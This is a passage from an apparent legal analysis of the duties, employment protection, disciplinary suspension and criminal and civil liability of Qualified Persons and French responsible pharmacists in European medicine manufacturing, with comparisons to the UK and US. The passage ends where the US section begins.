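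A QP who wins a dismissal case may still be worse off than before. Many German dismissal cases end in a settlement, with the employee taking money instead of returning to the job. The ECA Foundation reports that a German QP who leaves the company loses the status until another manufacturer nominates them, whereas an Italian QP can look for work as a recognised QP the next day.

In Ireland, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for making a protected disclosure, with compensation of up to five years' pay. The Act excludes wrongdoing that it is the worker's own function to detect, unless the wrongdoing involves an act or omission by the employer. The exclusion would therefore rarely apply to a QP who reports that their own company has pressed for an unlawful release.

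British law, which is separate from EU law, protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows, for example, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health. An employee dismissed mainly for such a disclosure can claim unfair dismissal from the first day of employment, and compensation has no upper limit. The employee can also ask a tribunal, within seven days of dismissal, to keep the contract running until the full hearing. A contract QP who runs an independent business may fall outside these rules because they protect only workers.

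A whistleblowing claim can also fail because of how the employee made the disclosure. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 2022, the bank had dismissed its head of financial audit after she criticised a legal agreement and fell out with the head of legal. The tribunal found that her criticisms were protected disclosures, but that the bank had dismissed her for the way she questioned a colleague's competence, which the tribunal treated as a separate matter. Her whistleblowing claim failed, although she won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. A QP who tells the head of production that an investigation is inadequate is in much the same position, because it is difficult to say so without criticising whoever carried it out.

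### The French responsible pharmacist

France gives its responsible pharmacist a much stronger position inside the company. The pharmacist is one of the company's legal officers, such as its president, chief executive, deputy chief executive or joint manager, and the board or the general meeting makes the appointment. *Pharmacien Responsable & Pharmacien Responsable Intérimaire* (2017), a guide by the Ordre national des pharmaciens, the body that registers French pharmacists, describes this arrangement. The principle extends to organisations such as associations, where the president, another member of the executive committee or one of the people in charge of management takes the role, according to French Business Law's *Article R5124-34*.

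French Business Law's *Article R5124-36 of the French Public Health Code*, a law firm's copy and translation of the provision, sets out the responsible pharmacist's powers. The responsible pharmacist organises and supervises all the company's pharmaceutical operations, from manufacture and storage to advertising and recalls, and signs its applications for marketing authorisations. They have authority over the company's assistant pharmacists and the delegate pharmacists who oversee individual sites. The company needs the responsible pharmacist's approval to hire any of these colleagues and must consult the responsible pharmacist before dismissing one. A site director would therefore struggle to get around a stubborn responsible pharmacist by recruiting a more compliant deputy.

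Two of the powers deal directly with pressure. Under one, the responsible pharmacist takes part in any deliberations of the board or another executive body that may affect their duties. The Ordre national des pharmaciens interprets this as covering executive committees the company has created itself, so management cannot avoid the rule by moving the decision to a differently named meeting.

The other power is also a duty, because the responsible pharmacist must inform the director general of the ANSM, the French medicines regulator, of any disagreement with a management body about how to apply public-health rules. Colleagues may regard an ordinary QP who contacts the regulator as disloyal for choosing to take the dispute outside the company, but the French pharmacist can reply that the law required it. Managers also know that if they persist, the regulator should hear about it.

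This only works if the pharmacist speaks up early. In a judgment of November 1992, the Lyon court of appeal held a responsible pharmacist criminally liable after the company sold a medicine without a marketing authorisation. The pharmacist had written many letters to senior management opposing the sale. But the judges found no proof that the pharmacist had used their full authority to have the medicine withdrawn, and the pharmacist had not warned the authorities until two months after sales began. The Ordre national des pharmaciens concludes that repeated, documented opposition does not by itself clear the pharmacist, though it notes that the case law is old and sparse.

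Some companies have not given the role the standing it has in law. In March 2016 the head of the ANSM and two section presidents of the Ordre wrote to company presidents, responsible pharmacists and legal departments. They said they were hearing more and more often about the position companies gave the responsible pharmacist and its consequences for the quality of medicines. They insisted that the pharmacist must be able to take decisions independently and is the final decision-maker in France on the matters assigned by law. The letter gives no figures. Perroy (2017) reproduces it in full in *Le pharmacien responsable de l'exploitant*.

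Perroy, a law professor and practising lawyer, says part of the difficulty comes from international groups. A foreign parent company may mistake the responsible pharmacist for an ordinary QP, whose role is limited to manufacturing. The parent may also decide on its own to stop selling a medicine, leaving the French pharmacist unable to give the regulator the notice and reasons that the law requires. The public health code does not specify whom the pharmacist reports to, so Perroy advises pharmacists to defend their independence by securing the right place on the organisation chart and staying visible to colleagues and the authorities.

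The French model can offer less job security than an ordinary employment contract. A company's articles or its appointment decision determine how it may remove the responsible pharmacist, and in practice it can often do so at will. A pharmacist removed in a humiliating way may win damages, but the office carries no public unemployment insurance. Some responsible pharmacists also have an employment contract for a different job in the company. Dismissal law protects that job, and the company must follow a separate procedure to end it.

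A pharmacist who is removed, or whose expired term the company doesn't renew, can ask the Ordre's central council for an opinion on whether he or she failed in their public-health duties. The council hears both sides first, according to French Business Law's *Article R5124-37*. A favourable opinion may help the pharmacist find another post, but it does not restore the old one. In November 2011 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treated these opinions as advisory and held that they do not bind the ordinary courts.

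The regulator may also learn of the change late. Under *Article R5124-35*, as published by French Business Law, the company has a month to notify the ANSM of a new responsible pharmacist. The online portal described in ANSM's *Rappel des missions et responsabilité du pharmacien responsable* (2021) also accepts notice that a pharmacist has left the role. Unless the pharmacist has already reported the disagreement, several batches could leave the factory under a successor before anyone outside the company asks what happened.

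Whistleblower law also covers the responsible pharmacist. France strengthened its rules in 2022 to implement the EU directive, and they protect members of management bodies as well as employees. This matters because the company can remove the pharmacist without giving a reason.

### What the British code advises

QPs outside France mostly have to decide for themselves when to involve the regulator. The British *QP Code of Practice* gives them steps to follow. A QP who finds a problem that casts doubt on a batch must make sure that the appropriate senior executives are fully aware of it, even if a line manager already knows and has done nothing. If part of the quality system breaches the rules, the QP must also ensure that the company corrects it.

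If the pressure continues, the QP may ask their professional body for confidential advice, preferably after telling the employer. Each of the three bodies has an officer who can put them in touch with an experienced QP. This helps them check whether the refusal seems reasonable or they have misread the rule before the argument gets worse. A lone QP at a small company may have no colleague who has ever refused a batch, so outside advice is especially useful to them.

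The code also encourages QPs to build a good working relationship with inspectors and notes that they may wish to consult one outside an inspection. Unlike the French rule, this is not an obligation. If two QPs at the same site have a significant disagreement they cannot settle, they should go to senior management. The worried QP may then contact the professional body or the regulator. This provides a way to challenge a company that takes its doubtful batches to the more obliging colleague.

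Some of the advice is meant to prevent disputes. QPs should bring the code to the attention of senior management and, where practical, the chief executive or site head. They should also explain their legal role to other departments and warn management if there are too few QPs for the work. A sales director who already knows that a QP can lose their professional standing over a wrongful signature may be less inclined to ask for one.

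A QP who refuses the 16-minute batch would be wise to do so in writing, with the reasons and the evidence that would change their mind. The company then knows what it would need to provide. The QP also has a dated record, and a later whistleblower claim may depend on whether they raised the problem before the company began to criticize their work.

Some QPs have no professional body to turn to when an employer pressures them. In Germany, pharmacists, doctors and vets who have passed the state examination have professional rules of conduct, but according to the ECA Foundation, other QPs have no such code. A German QP who is a chemist can still contact the local inspectorate, a lawyer or the European QP Association, though the association has no disciplinary powers over employers.

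### Cases and surveys

Few court cases show how these protections work for QPs. No well-known European judgment decides whether a company may dismiss a QP for refusing to certify a batch. The French decisions of 1992 and 2011 come closest, but one concerned the pharmacist's own guilt and the other the status of the Ordre's opinions. The small number of cases is a poor guide to how often such dismissals happen, because employment disputes commonly end in confidential settlements. A QP who expects to work in a small industry for another 20 years has good reason to accept one.

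A better-documented case comes from the United States, which has no QPs. In 2002 Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at GlaxoSmithKline, investigated the company's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, and found serious problems, including mix-ups between medicines. She urged the company to stop shipments. It dismissed her in 2003, and she took her evidence to the authorities. In 2010 the company agreed to pay $750 million to settle criminal and civil claims over medicines from the factory, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty. Eckard received about $96 million under a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. EU whistleblower law offers no comparable reward. The case shows that a large company can dismiss a senior quality specialist who turns out to be right, but not how often this happens.

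There seems to be no published survey with a clear sample and method that measures how often European QPs face pressure to certify. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* concerned shortages and did not ask whether an employer had pressed members to certify.

Such a survey would be difficult to do well. A general question about "pressure" would count a polite reminder about a deadline the same as a threat of dismissal. Researchers would learn more by asking how often in the past year a manager had asked the QP to reverse a refusal, or had passed the batch to another QP. They would also need to reach people who have left the profession, because a survey of current QPs would miss those who refused a batch and never worked as a QP again.

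## How a QP can be suspended or removed

Article 52 of the 2001 Directive contains the only sanction in EU law specifically for QPs. Member states must ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through "appropriate administrative measures" or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. A state may also allow a QP to be temporarily suspended once administrative or disciplinary proceedings have begun for failing in those duties. Any criminal or civil liability comes from national law.

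The rule in Article 52 has hardly changed since 1975, and it leaves most of the detail to the member states. A state doesn't have to allow suspension, and the article doesn't set a maximum length or define how serious the failure must be. It doesn't mention permanent removal either, although a state can provide for it as an administrative measure.

An authority can suspend a QP as soon as proceedings start, before it has proved anything. This is hard on a QP who is innocent, but an investigation may take months, and without a suspension a QP suspected of signing for tests that never took place could go on certifying medicines in the meantime.

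### Suspension at several companies at once

Article 154 of the New Directive keeps the choice between administrative measures and a code, and suspension remains optional. In the Council of the EU's compromise text, the article adds that a suspension "applies to all manufacturing authorisations concerned", which most naturally means every authorisation that names the QP.

Contract QPs could lose the most work from the change. Suppose a contractor certifies for six small companies, and inspectors find that she signed for several batches at one of them without looking at the records. Article 52 already allows a state to suspend the person, so it could stop her work everywhere. But a state that treats the QP as an entry on one company's authorisation might suspend her only at that company. Under Article 154, a suspension would stop her work at all six. This makes sense if she is habitually careless,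 but it is harder on the other five companies if the problem was specific to one site, for example because managers there hid deviations from her.

The wording doesn't make clear whether a suspension applies to authorisations issued by another member state. A contractor may serve as QP under both a German and a Belgian authorisation, and a German inspectorate has no power over the Belgian one. Article 154 requires authorities to cooperate on suspensions only in decentralised manufacturing, where a central site and a hospital may be in different countries. The EU database described in Article 188 will hold GMP certificates and findings of non-compliance, but these concern companies and sites, so it may not include a suspended QP's name. The authorisation may not name the QP either, since the ECA Foundation notes that the annex listing a company's QPs is optional and that Belgium does not issue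 it. The Belgian regulator might therefore learn of a German suspension only if someone reported it.

The New Directive also gives the authorities more grounds for proceedings, because Article 154 covers all the duties in Article 153. These include the new duties to audit decentralised sites and to send the local authority a yearly list of changes. A QP who forgot to send the list would have failed in a duty, though an authority would struggle to justify suspending them for that alone.

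### From an inspection finding to a decision

The procedure for disciplining a QP varies by country, as EU law does not set a single one. A case usually starts with an inspection or a complaint. An inspector might compare the register with the laboratory's reports and find that the QP certified a batch of injections on Tuesday, although the sterility test didn't finish until Friday. A colleague may report that the QP signs whatever the production manager hands over, or the regulator may examine the certificate after a recall.

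Before adopting an inspection report, the authority must let the "inspected entity" comment on it, a rule that the Council of the EU kept in Article 188. That entity is the company, so a QP who has fallen out with management may have no say in the reply. The company might blame the QP for a fault in its own quality system, and the QP might not find out until the authority opens a case against them personally.

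The regulator then has to decide how much of the fault is the QP's own. If the laboratory's software showed a pass before the test was over, the main question is whether there were earlier signs of trouble. If the QP signed a pile of blank certificates before going on holiday, the fault is clearly the QP's own. For a modest failing, the regulator can ask the company for a plan, such as giving a contract QP more time on site or adding a second QP for sterile products. If the failing is serious, the regulator can begin proceedings against the QP and, where national law allows, suspend them immediately.

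Removal usually means taking the QP's name off the company's authorisation. In states where QP status depends on a manufacturer's nomination, such as Germany, a QP named on only one authorisation also loses the status. The ECA Foundation reports that the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal work the same way. In Italy, the authorities would have to deal separately with the QP's entry in the national register.

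German law acts on the QP indirectly, through the company's manufacturing authorisation. Under the German Medicines Act, the authority can refuse the authorisation if the QP lacks the reliability the work requires. If the authority discovers the problem later, it can suspend or revoke the authorisation, which the company can normally avoid by appointing another QP. The first QP then loses the post without a professional tribunal having judged their conduct.

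In the United Kingdom, where EU law no longer applies, the regulator can bar a person from acting as a QP if it concludes that they are failing in their duties. It must first give the QP and the licence holder a chance to respond, orally or in writing. According to the *QP Code of Practice*, the regulator can remove the QP's name from any manufacturer's authorisation, and it may suspend the QP once proceedings begin.

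The case may also go to a professional body. In France, the head of the ANSM, the medicines regulator, can bring a complaint against a responsible pharmacist before the disciplinary chamber of the Ordre national des pharmaciens. The penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban on practising pharmacy, and temporary bans can last up to five years. A pharmacist can appeal to the Ordre's national council and then, on points of law, to the Conseil d'État. In the United Kingdom, the professional bodies also inform the regulator of their misconduct cases, so a complaint to the Royal Society of Chemistry can lead to a change to a company's licence.

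Neither Article 52 nor Article 154 guarantees the QP a hearing or an appeal, but other rules provide much of this protection. Article 125 of the 2001 Directive requires authorities to give detailed reasons for decisions they take under it, and to tell the person concerned how to challenge them and by when. The European Convention on Human Rights goes further by guaranteeing a fair hearing. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v Belgium* (1981), three doctors challenged the Belgian medical association's decisions to suspend them. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair hearing applies when disciplinary proceedings determine whether someone may continue to practise their profession. A QP facing removal could rely on the same principle. It is less helpful against a short interim suspension, because the authority can argue that it has not decided anything yet.

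### When a company loses its only QP

If an authority suspends the only QP at the Irish tablet factory, the factory cannot release another batch until it has a replacement. It may be able to keep pressing and packing tablets for a while, but every finished batch stays in quarantine. At 200 batches a year, a six-week gap would leave about 23 batches waiting. The suspension does not make batches that the QP certified earlier illegal, but the company would be wise to have another QP review them. It may have to recall some if the review finds defects or missing tests.

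A contract QP could stand in, but only after learning the products and the quality system, and in some states only with the authority's approval. A company that goes without a QP for long risks losing its manufacturing authorisation, so it can't simply wait for the proceedings to end.

Suspending a QP can therefore harm the company far more than it harms the QP. At a site with five QPs, the other four could take over the work within days. A company with only one might lose weeks of sales for the same misconduct, and if it is the main supplier of an important medicine, patients would be harmed too. This gives the regulator a reason to hesitate, or to delay the suspension until a replacement is ready. Hospitals that make cell therapies under a central site's QP would have even less time, because some of their products expire within hours.

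Companies can prepare for a QP's suspension or removal by having a deputy. The 2001 Directive does not expressly require one, but annual leave and illness are reason enough to have a deputy. France requires companies to appoint an interim responsible pharmacist to take over when the responsible pharmacist is absent or unable to act. According to the ECA Foundation, Israel, which is outside the EU, expects a company with one QP to have an alternative named in its approval, and to notify the health ministry if the permanent QP goes on holiday for more than 45 days.

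### Codes that cover only some QPs

Article 52 lets states choose between administrative measures and a professional code, so whether a QP is subject to professional discipline depends on where they work and what they studied. In 2024 the European QP Association knew of no authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area that had written a code specifically for QPs. The association has its own code, but expelling a member would not stop that person from certifying medicines.

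Often the code that applies is that of the QP's original profession. The French responsible pharmacist, for example, must follow the pharmacists' code of ethics. German professional rules cover pharmacists but not chemists, so if a pharmacist and a chemist were both QPs at the same German factory and signed for the same untested batch, they could face different consequences. The inspectorate could act against either of them, but only the pharmacist would also have to answer to a professional chamber, and could lose the licence to practise pharmacy as well as the QP post.

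The British bodies have gone furthest in writing rules specifically for QPs. Their *QP Code of Practice* covers pharmacists, chemists and biologists. It is formally guidance, but the regulator may refer to it in disciplinary proceedings. Under the Code, a QP commits misconduct by certifying a batch "intentionally or unintentionally" without ensuring that the relevant tests and checks have taken place. A QP who signs before the sterility result arrives is therefore guilty of misconduct, whether they misread a date or knew the result was missing. A panel would presumably impose very different penalties in these two cases. Penalties can be as severe as removal from the professional register.

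The same passage covers certification that does not comply with GMP or the marketing authorisation. Read literally, it could apply to a QP who certified valsartan tablets without knowing that the Chinese factory had breached GMP. That would be harsh, and probably no panel would read the code that way. It would be better to read the code as requiring the checks that a competent QP would have made, and the code would be clearer if it said so.

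British legislation contains a more precise duty. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, the QP must ensure that documents show each batch meets the requirements, and these documents must be available to the regulator for at least five years. If all the tests took place but nobody can find the results, the regulator can show a breach without proving that the batch was defective.

A code written for QPs has advantages over one written for pharmacists in general. It can cover the situations in which QPs go wrong. The British code, for example, tells them to decline to certify unfamiliar types of product. It would also treat the German chemist and the German pharmacist equally. But a code that makes no allowance for honest mistakes could make QPs slower to admit them, and a company needs to know quickly if a batch went out without its test result.

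### Disciplinary cases

No disciplinary decision against a QP seems to have become a standard reference for the profession. The *QP Code of Practice* sets out the possible penalties but cites no case in which they were imposed. The best-known French judgment, the Lyon decision of 1992 against a responsible pharmacist, came from a criminal court.

The French Ordre publishes disciplinary decisions, usually without names, and so does the General Pharmaceutical Council, which has kept the register of pharmacists in Great Britain since 2010. But most of the pharmacists they regulate work in shops and hospitals, so anyone counting QP cases would have to pick them out from decisions about dispensing errors and stolen medicines, and would still miss QPs who are chemists or biologists. The difficulty of finding QP cases therefore does not show that discipline is rare.

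Administrative removals are harder to trace. When a QP's name disappears from an authorisation, an outsider cannot tell whether the regulator insisted on it, the company dismissed the QP or the QP retired. A company that expects a suspension may also replace the QP first, and the authority may then decide it has nothing left to pursue.

Without a common record, nobody can say how often European QPs lose the right to certify, or whether a missing test result leads to a warning in one country and a ban in another. Even a full list of penalties would not give a rate, because there is no reliable count of QPs. Published cases could also help a QP who is under pressure to sign, by showing that a colleague who gave way lost their career. Regulators could publish a short summary each year, without names, of what each QP did, what the penalty was and how long it lasted.

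## Criminal and civil liability for a wrongful certification

A QP who wrongly certifies a batch may be prosecuted or sued for damages, as well as losing the role. National law determines criminal liability, so the same false register entry can lead to a modest fine in one country and a prison sentence in another.

### Germany

Section 14 of the German Medicines Act (English version provided by juris) requires a manufacturer to have a QP, and section 19 gives the QP the duty to ensure that each batch complies. The criminal offences are in sections 95 to 97, and none of them names the QP. They apply to any person who commits one of the listed acts, so a prosecutor who relies on them must show more than a breach of section 19.

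The acts in section 95 that matter most to QPs are placing an unsafe medicine on the market, and making or marketing a medicine that falls significantly short in quality because someone departed from recognised pharmaceutical rules. Anyone who does either intentionally faces up to three years in prison or a fine. In particularly serious cases, such as those that endanger the health of many people or expose someone to a risk of death, the sentence is one to ten years. Negligence carries up to one year in prison or a fine.

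Renger and Wesch (2022) point out in *Rechtsgrundlagen für die Vertragsbeziehungen zu einer externen Sachkundigen Person* that German law counts release as part of manufacture. By that definition, a QP who releases a seriously substandard batch has taken part in manufacturing it, even though the operators made the tablets and the company sold them. Renger and Wesch were writing about contracts, though, and a criminal court might read the offence more narrowly.

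Section 96 covers less serious acts, such as marketing a medicine that has no marketing authorisation, and carries up to one year in prison. Most of these acts are administrative offences under section 97 if committed negligently, with a maximum fine of €25,000. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to tell the authority about a change of QP. Section 97 also allows ordinances to add offences, so a German QP needs to know the manufacturing ordinance as well as the Act.

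Section 95 depends on the condition of the medicine, so it may not cover a clear breach of the QP's duty. A German QP who certified the tablets at 94.2 per cent of the labelled strength would have broken section 19, but a court might decide that tablets 0.8 percentage points below the limit do not fall significantly short in quality, and leave the matter to the inspectorate.

The ordinary criminal code can be harsher than medicines law. A bad batch that injures a patient can lead to up to three years in prison for negligent bodily injury, and one that kills a patient can lead to up to five for negligent killing. Courts have applied such offences to people who never met the victims. In 1990 the German Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had left a leather spray on sale after customers reported breathing problems. A prosecutor would probably cite that judgment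 against a QP who kept certifying a medicine after similar complaints.

Fraud carries up to five years in prison, or ten in especially serious cases. The prosecutor must prove that the QP deceived someone for unlawful gain, but the gain can go to another person. A QP who falsely certifies a batch so that the employer gets paid could therefore commit fraud even if the QP receives no extra pay.

Forgery is usually the wrong charge for a false certificate. In German law, forgery means deceiving others about who issued a document, so a production manager who signs in the QP's name commits it, but a QP who signs a false certificate in their own name does not.

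### Austria, France and two countries outside the EU

Austria has an offence specifically for QPs. *§ 83 AMG Verwaltungsstrafbestimmungen*, on the Austrian legal database JUSLINE, applies to a QP who breaches the duties in the rules on running medicines factories. JUSLINE's *§ 84 AMG* sets larger fines for substandard medicines, and its *§ 82b AMG Gerichtlich strafbare Handlungen* sets the prison sentence for falsifying medicines. Switzerland is outside the EU, but its medicines statute, the *Bundesgesetz vom 15. Dezember 2000 über Arzneimittel und Medizinprodukte* (2000), available on droit-bilingue.ch, is a useful comparison because it punishes breaches of a duty of care directly. The French offences in the table come from the general Penal Code.

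| Country | Offence | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Who can commit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Breaching a QP's duties | Negligence is enough | €7,500, or €14,000 for a repeat offence | The QP |
| Austria | Making or marketing medicines that fail quality requirements | Negligence is enough | €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat offence | Anyone responsible |
| Austria | Falsifying medicines in order to supply them | Intent | Three years in prison | Anyone |
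| France | Carelessly causing an injury that stops the victim working for more than three months | Negligence, with a stricter test for indirect causes | Two years in prison and €30,000 | Anyone, including a company |
| France | Carelessly causing a death | The same | Three years in prison and €45,000 | Anyone, including a company |
| Switzerland (non-EU) | Breaching a duty of care or the conditions of an authorisation | Intent | Three years in prison | Anyone |

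The two Austrian fines apply only if the act is not a crime that the courts would try. A company also risks the larger fine if it gives the QP's tasks to an unqualified person, who risks the smaller one.

An Austrian QP may find a case hard to defend, even though the fine is small. Under Austria's general law on administrative offences, if an offence does not require harm or danger, the authority may presume negligence unless the accused credibly shows otherwise. A QP who signed before the sterility result arrived would have to explain why, even if every vial was sterile. The fine for a substandard batch normally falls on the directors who represent the company, unless it has formally appointed someone else to answer for such offences. A QP has reason to consider that appointment carefully, because it would make them liable for the fine.

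The stricter French test matters because QPs rarely harm anyone directly. If a person's carelessness only helped to create the situation that led to the injury, the court must find either that they plainly and deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or that they committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. A QP who certifies a batch without checking the sterility result probably meets that test, while one who misreads a line in a 300-page batch record probably doesn't.

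In the United Kingdom, also outside the EU, *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* make a director, secretary or similar officer guilty along with the company if they consented to its offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect (*Provisions relating to offences*). This rule covers a QP who sits on the board, but not one who is only an employee.

The British regulations let some defendants avoid conviction by proving that they took all due care and that someone else was at fault. This defence covers offences involving labelling, advertising and child-resistant containers, among others, but not batch certification.

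### What the QP knew

Under most of these laws, a QP's liability depends on what they knew or should have known. Suppose a QP in Germany certifies injections before the sterility test has finished, and the injections turn out to contain bacteria.

If the QP knew that the test was still running and accepted the risk, a court could find intent, because German law does not require the QP to have wanted the contamination. If patients were in danger of death, the sentence could reach ten years. A manager who persuaded the QP to sign could, as an instigator, face the same range of penalties as the QP. If every vial proves sterile, the certificate is still false, but section 95 may not apply because nothing is wrong with the medicine. In Austria, the authorities could fine the QP whether or not the vials were sterile, because the offence there is the breach of duty.

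Records are unlikely to protect a QP who knew the certification was wrongful. An email in which they objected before giving in might reduce the sentence, but it would also prove that they knew.

Careless certification is harder to judge. Suppose the QP never opens the report on the batch that an operator mixed for 16 minutes instead of 20. Some of the tablets contain too much of the active substance, and a patient's blood pressure drops so far that she falls and breaks her hip. To convict the QP of negligent injury, the prosecutor must prove that a competent QP would have read the report, that the excess dose caused the fall, and that reading the report would have kept the batch off the market. The defence can plausibly contest the last point, because a careful QP might have certified the batch on the same evidence.

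Colleagues may share the blame, for example if a reviewer left the short mixing time out of the summary. *§ 12 AMWHV Personal in leitender und in verantwortlicher Stellung* (gesetze.legal) requires German companies to define, in writing or electronically, the QP's area of responsibility and the tasks of the heads of production and quality control. A court can use these documents to work out whose job it was to notice the problem.

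The QP's best defence is a record of the information they had when they signed. It should include the dated test results, the deviation report, the risk assessment, any agreement with other sites, and the QP's own notes of the questions they asked. Electronic records can help or harm the QP because they may show how long the QP had the file open.

A QP who took proper care but certified a batch with a hidden defect should not be guilty under any of the German, Austrian, French or Swiss offences above, because they all require some fault. Most QPs who certified contaminated valsartan were probably in this position. Their defence would rest on the supplier's audit report, the declaration about the active substance and the passing test results. A prosecutor would look for a warning in the file, such as a notice that the supplier had changed its process, and ask what the QP did about it.

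British law, like EU law, waives the import tests for medicines from approved countries. If a laboratory in one of those countries misses an impurity, the QP does not have to explain why nobody in Britain repeated the test. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* require the regulator to review each of these arrangements at least every three years.

### Who pays an injured patient

An injured patient will normally claim against the company, because it has more money than the QP and the patient usually doesn't have to prove that anyone there was careless. The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must show that the medicine was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order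 the company to disclose evidence. The court must also presume a defect if the medicine did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.

An employed QP is not a manufacturer under this directive. A pharmacist who owns a small eye-drop factory and certifies its batches could be one if she runs the business in her own name. She would then be strictly liable as the manufacturer, and her liability would be the same if someone else certified the batches.

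The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A valsartan manufacturer would find this difficult, because the chemistry behind the contamination had been known for decades.

Germany has had its own strict liability for medicines since the 1970s, and EU law allows it to continue. Under section 84 of the Medicines Act, if a medicine kills or significantly injures someone and its harmful effects exceed what is tolerable according to current medical knowledge, the company that placed it on the German market must pay damages. If the medicine was capable of causing the injury, the court presumes that it did, unless the circumstances point to another possible cause. The patient can also demand information from the company.

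Compensation is capped at a capital sum of €600,000 for one person, or €120 million for everyone harmed by the same medicine, with separate limits for annuities. The company must have insurance or a bank guarantee for these amounts, and selling the medicine without this cover is an offence under section 96.

The patient can still sue a negligent QP under the ordinary law of damages, because section 91 of the Act preserves claims against other people. If both the QP and the company are liable, the patient can recover the whole sum from either. The QP and the company then divide it according to how much of the harm each caused.

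Employment law usually protects an employed QP from having to pay most of the damages. German labour courts do not make employees pay for slight negligence, and they divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence. Employees may have to pay in full for gross negligence, and normally do if they acted intentionally. If a patient sues the QP directly, the employer must cover any share that the QP would not have to pay under these rules, but this protection is worth little if the employer is insolvent.

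An employer must also prove that the QP was at fault. Renger and Wesch note that this can be difficult because German law judges employees by what they are personally capable of, not by a fixed result. Under Austrian law, employees likewise owe nothing for excusable mistakes, and courts can reduce what they owe for other negligent ones.

In the United Kingdom, an employer can in principle recover its loss from a negligent employee. The House of Lords allowed this in 1957 in *Lister v Romford Ice*, a case about a lorry driver, but employers and their insurers rarely try it.

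### Contract QPs and insurance

Employment law generally doesn't protect a contract QP, so the contract matters much more. Renger and Wesch compare two kinds of contract under German law. Under a contract for services, the QP promises to work carefully, and the client must normally pay the full fee even if the work is poor. Under a contract for work, the QP promises a result. If the result is defective, the client can ask for a correction, reduce the fee or, if the QP was at fault, claim damages.

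Renger and Wesch prefer the contract for work, because the client has to examine and accept the result, which documents the client's supervision of the QP. They define the result as a correct decision about the batch, whether that is a certificate or a refusal. A QP who rejects a batch that breaches GMP has therefore fulfilled the contract, and the client must accept the decision. This helps a contractor whose client refuses to pay for a rejection. But promising a correct decision is riskier for the QP than promising to take care, so a contractor might reasonably ask for a contract that requires only care.

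Under either contract, the client must keep supervising the work. Renger and Wesch stress that hiring a contractor adds a responsible person without relieving the client of responsibility. If the client has no QP, they think it should supervise the contractor through its head of quality control, as far as it reasonably can. A client that never looked at the contractor's work would find it hard to blame the contractor for everything.

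A Qualified Person who works as a contractor may be liable for far more than her fee. Suppose she earns €1,000 for a day on which she certifies five batches, and the recall of one of them costs the client €400,000. She can try to agree a limit on her liability with the client, but it would not bind an injured patient. Before she starts, she should ask whether the client's liability insurance covers contractors or only employees.

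A contract QP can buy her own professional indemnity insurance. It pays for claims over negligent mistakes but normally not over deliberate wrongdoing, and it does not usually pay criminal fines. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If she retires in June and cancels her policy, she may have no cover for a claim made in September over a batch she certified three years earlier. Insurers sell cover for the years after retirement, and she is likely to need it.

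### Prosecutions

There seems to be no well-known case of a court convicting a QP for wrongly certifying a batch. The closest is still the 1992 Lyon judgment against a French responsible pharmacist, which did not depend on a batch certificate.

In March 2024 a London court sentenced Kamlesh Vaghjiani, a former director of Kappin Ltd, and the company itself for falsifying data about Evotrox, a liquid medicine for an underactive thyroid. The case concerned a marketing authorisation rather than batch certification. According to the MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data*, it was the UK's first successful prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly giving the regulator false data to obtain such an authorisation.

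The first charge concerned false acidity and strength results in the 2006 licence application. The second concerned false chromatography data from November 2011, when the regulator was already investigating reports that Evotrox did not stay stable for its whole shelf life. Investigators uncovered the deception through independent tests and data from laboratory computers. Vaghjiani and the company changed their pleas to guilty in October 2023.

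Vaghjiani received concurrent sentences of eight and seven months, both suspended for 18 months. The court fined him and the company £50,000 each. They had already paid a confiscation order of about £1.08 million, which reflected the company's profit from the crime, and the company also had to pay £82,262 in prosecution costs. The MHRA found no evidence of harm to patients.

The MHRA describes Vaghjiani as a director and, in 2008, the quality assurance manager, but never as a QP. He might also have been one, since a quality assurance manager can be a QP, but neither charge depended on it because both concerned data for the regulator rather than the certification of a batch. A QP who certified Evotrox honestly would have been deceived too, because the approved shelf life was based on false figures.

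German courts have imprisoned people under section 95. In 2018 the regional court in Essen sentenced a pharmacist from Bottrop to 12 years for fraud and for supplying thousands of cancer infusions with too little active substance. He prepared them in his own pharmacy, which needed neither a manufacturing authorisation nor a QP for this work. In a case in HRR-Strafrecht, a database of criminal judgments, an illegal dealer received three years and three months for selling unsafe medicines and doping products. *Vorsatzanforderungen beim Inverkehrbringen bedenklicher Arzneimittel* (2022) discusses a man who sold two harmful preparations through his website and had taken one himself.

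None of these sellers worked within the batch certification system, which probably made them easier to prosecute. In a licensed factory with several departments, a prosecutor would have to establish who knew what, and most of the evidence would be in technical records that the company had written.

The statutes therefore support the QP's reputation for heavy personal liability more than the known cases do. A German QP can go to prison for negligence, but one who reads the file and refuses doubtful batches seems to face little risk of a criminal conviction. The evidence is thin, though, because many lower-court judgments are unpublished and a press report may call the defendant a director without mentioning that he was also the QP. German prosecutors can also drop a less serious case in return for a payment, with the court's consent, so some cases may have ended without a judgment.

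For most QPs, suspension or dismissal is probably the greater risk, because neither requires proof that the batch harmed anyone.

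## How the United States assigns responsibility for medicine quality

In the United States, a company's quality control unit decides whether a batch of medicine can go on sale. No individual has to certify the batch, and the government does not assess or recognise the people who work in the unit. But American criminal law extends to more senior people in the company than QP law does. A court can convict a senior manager who had the power to prevent an illegal shipment and failed to use it, even if the manager knew nothing about the shipment. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine after a 1975 case.

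### The quality control unit

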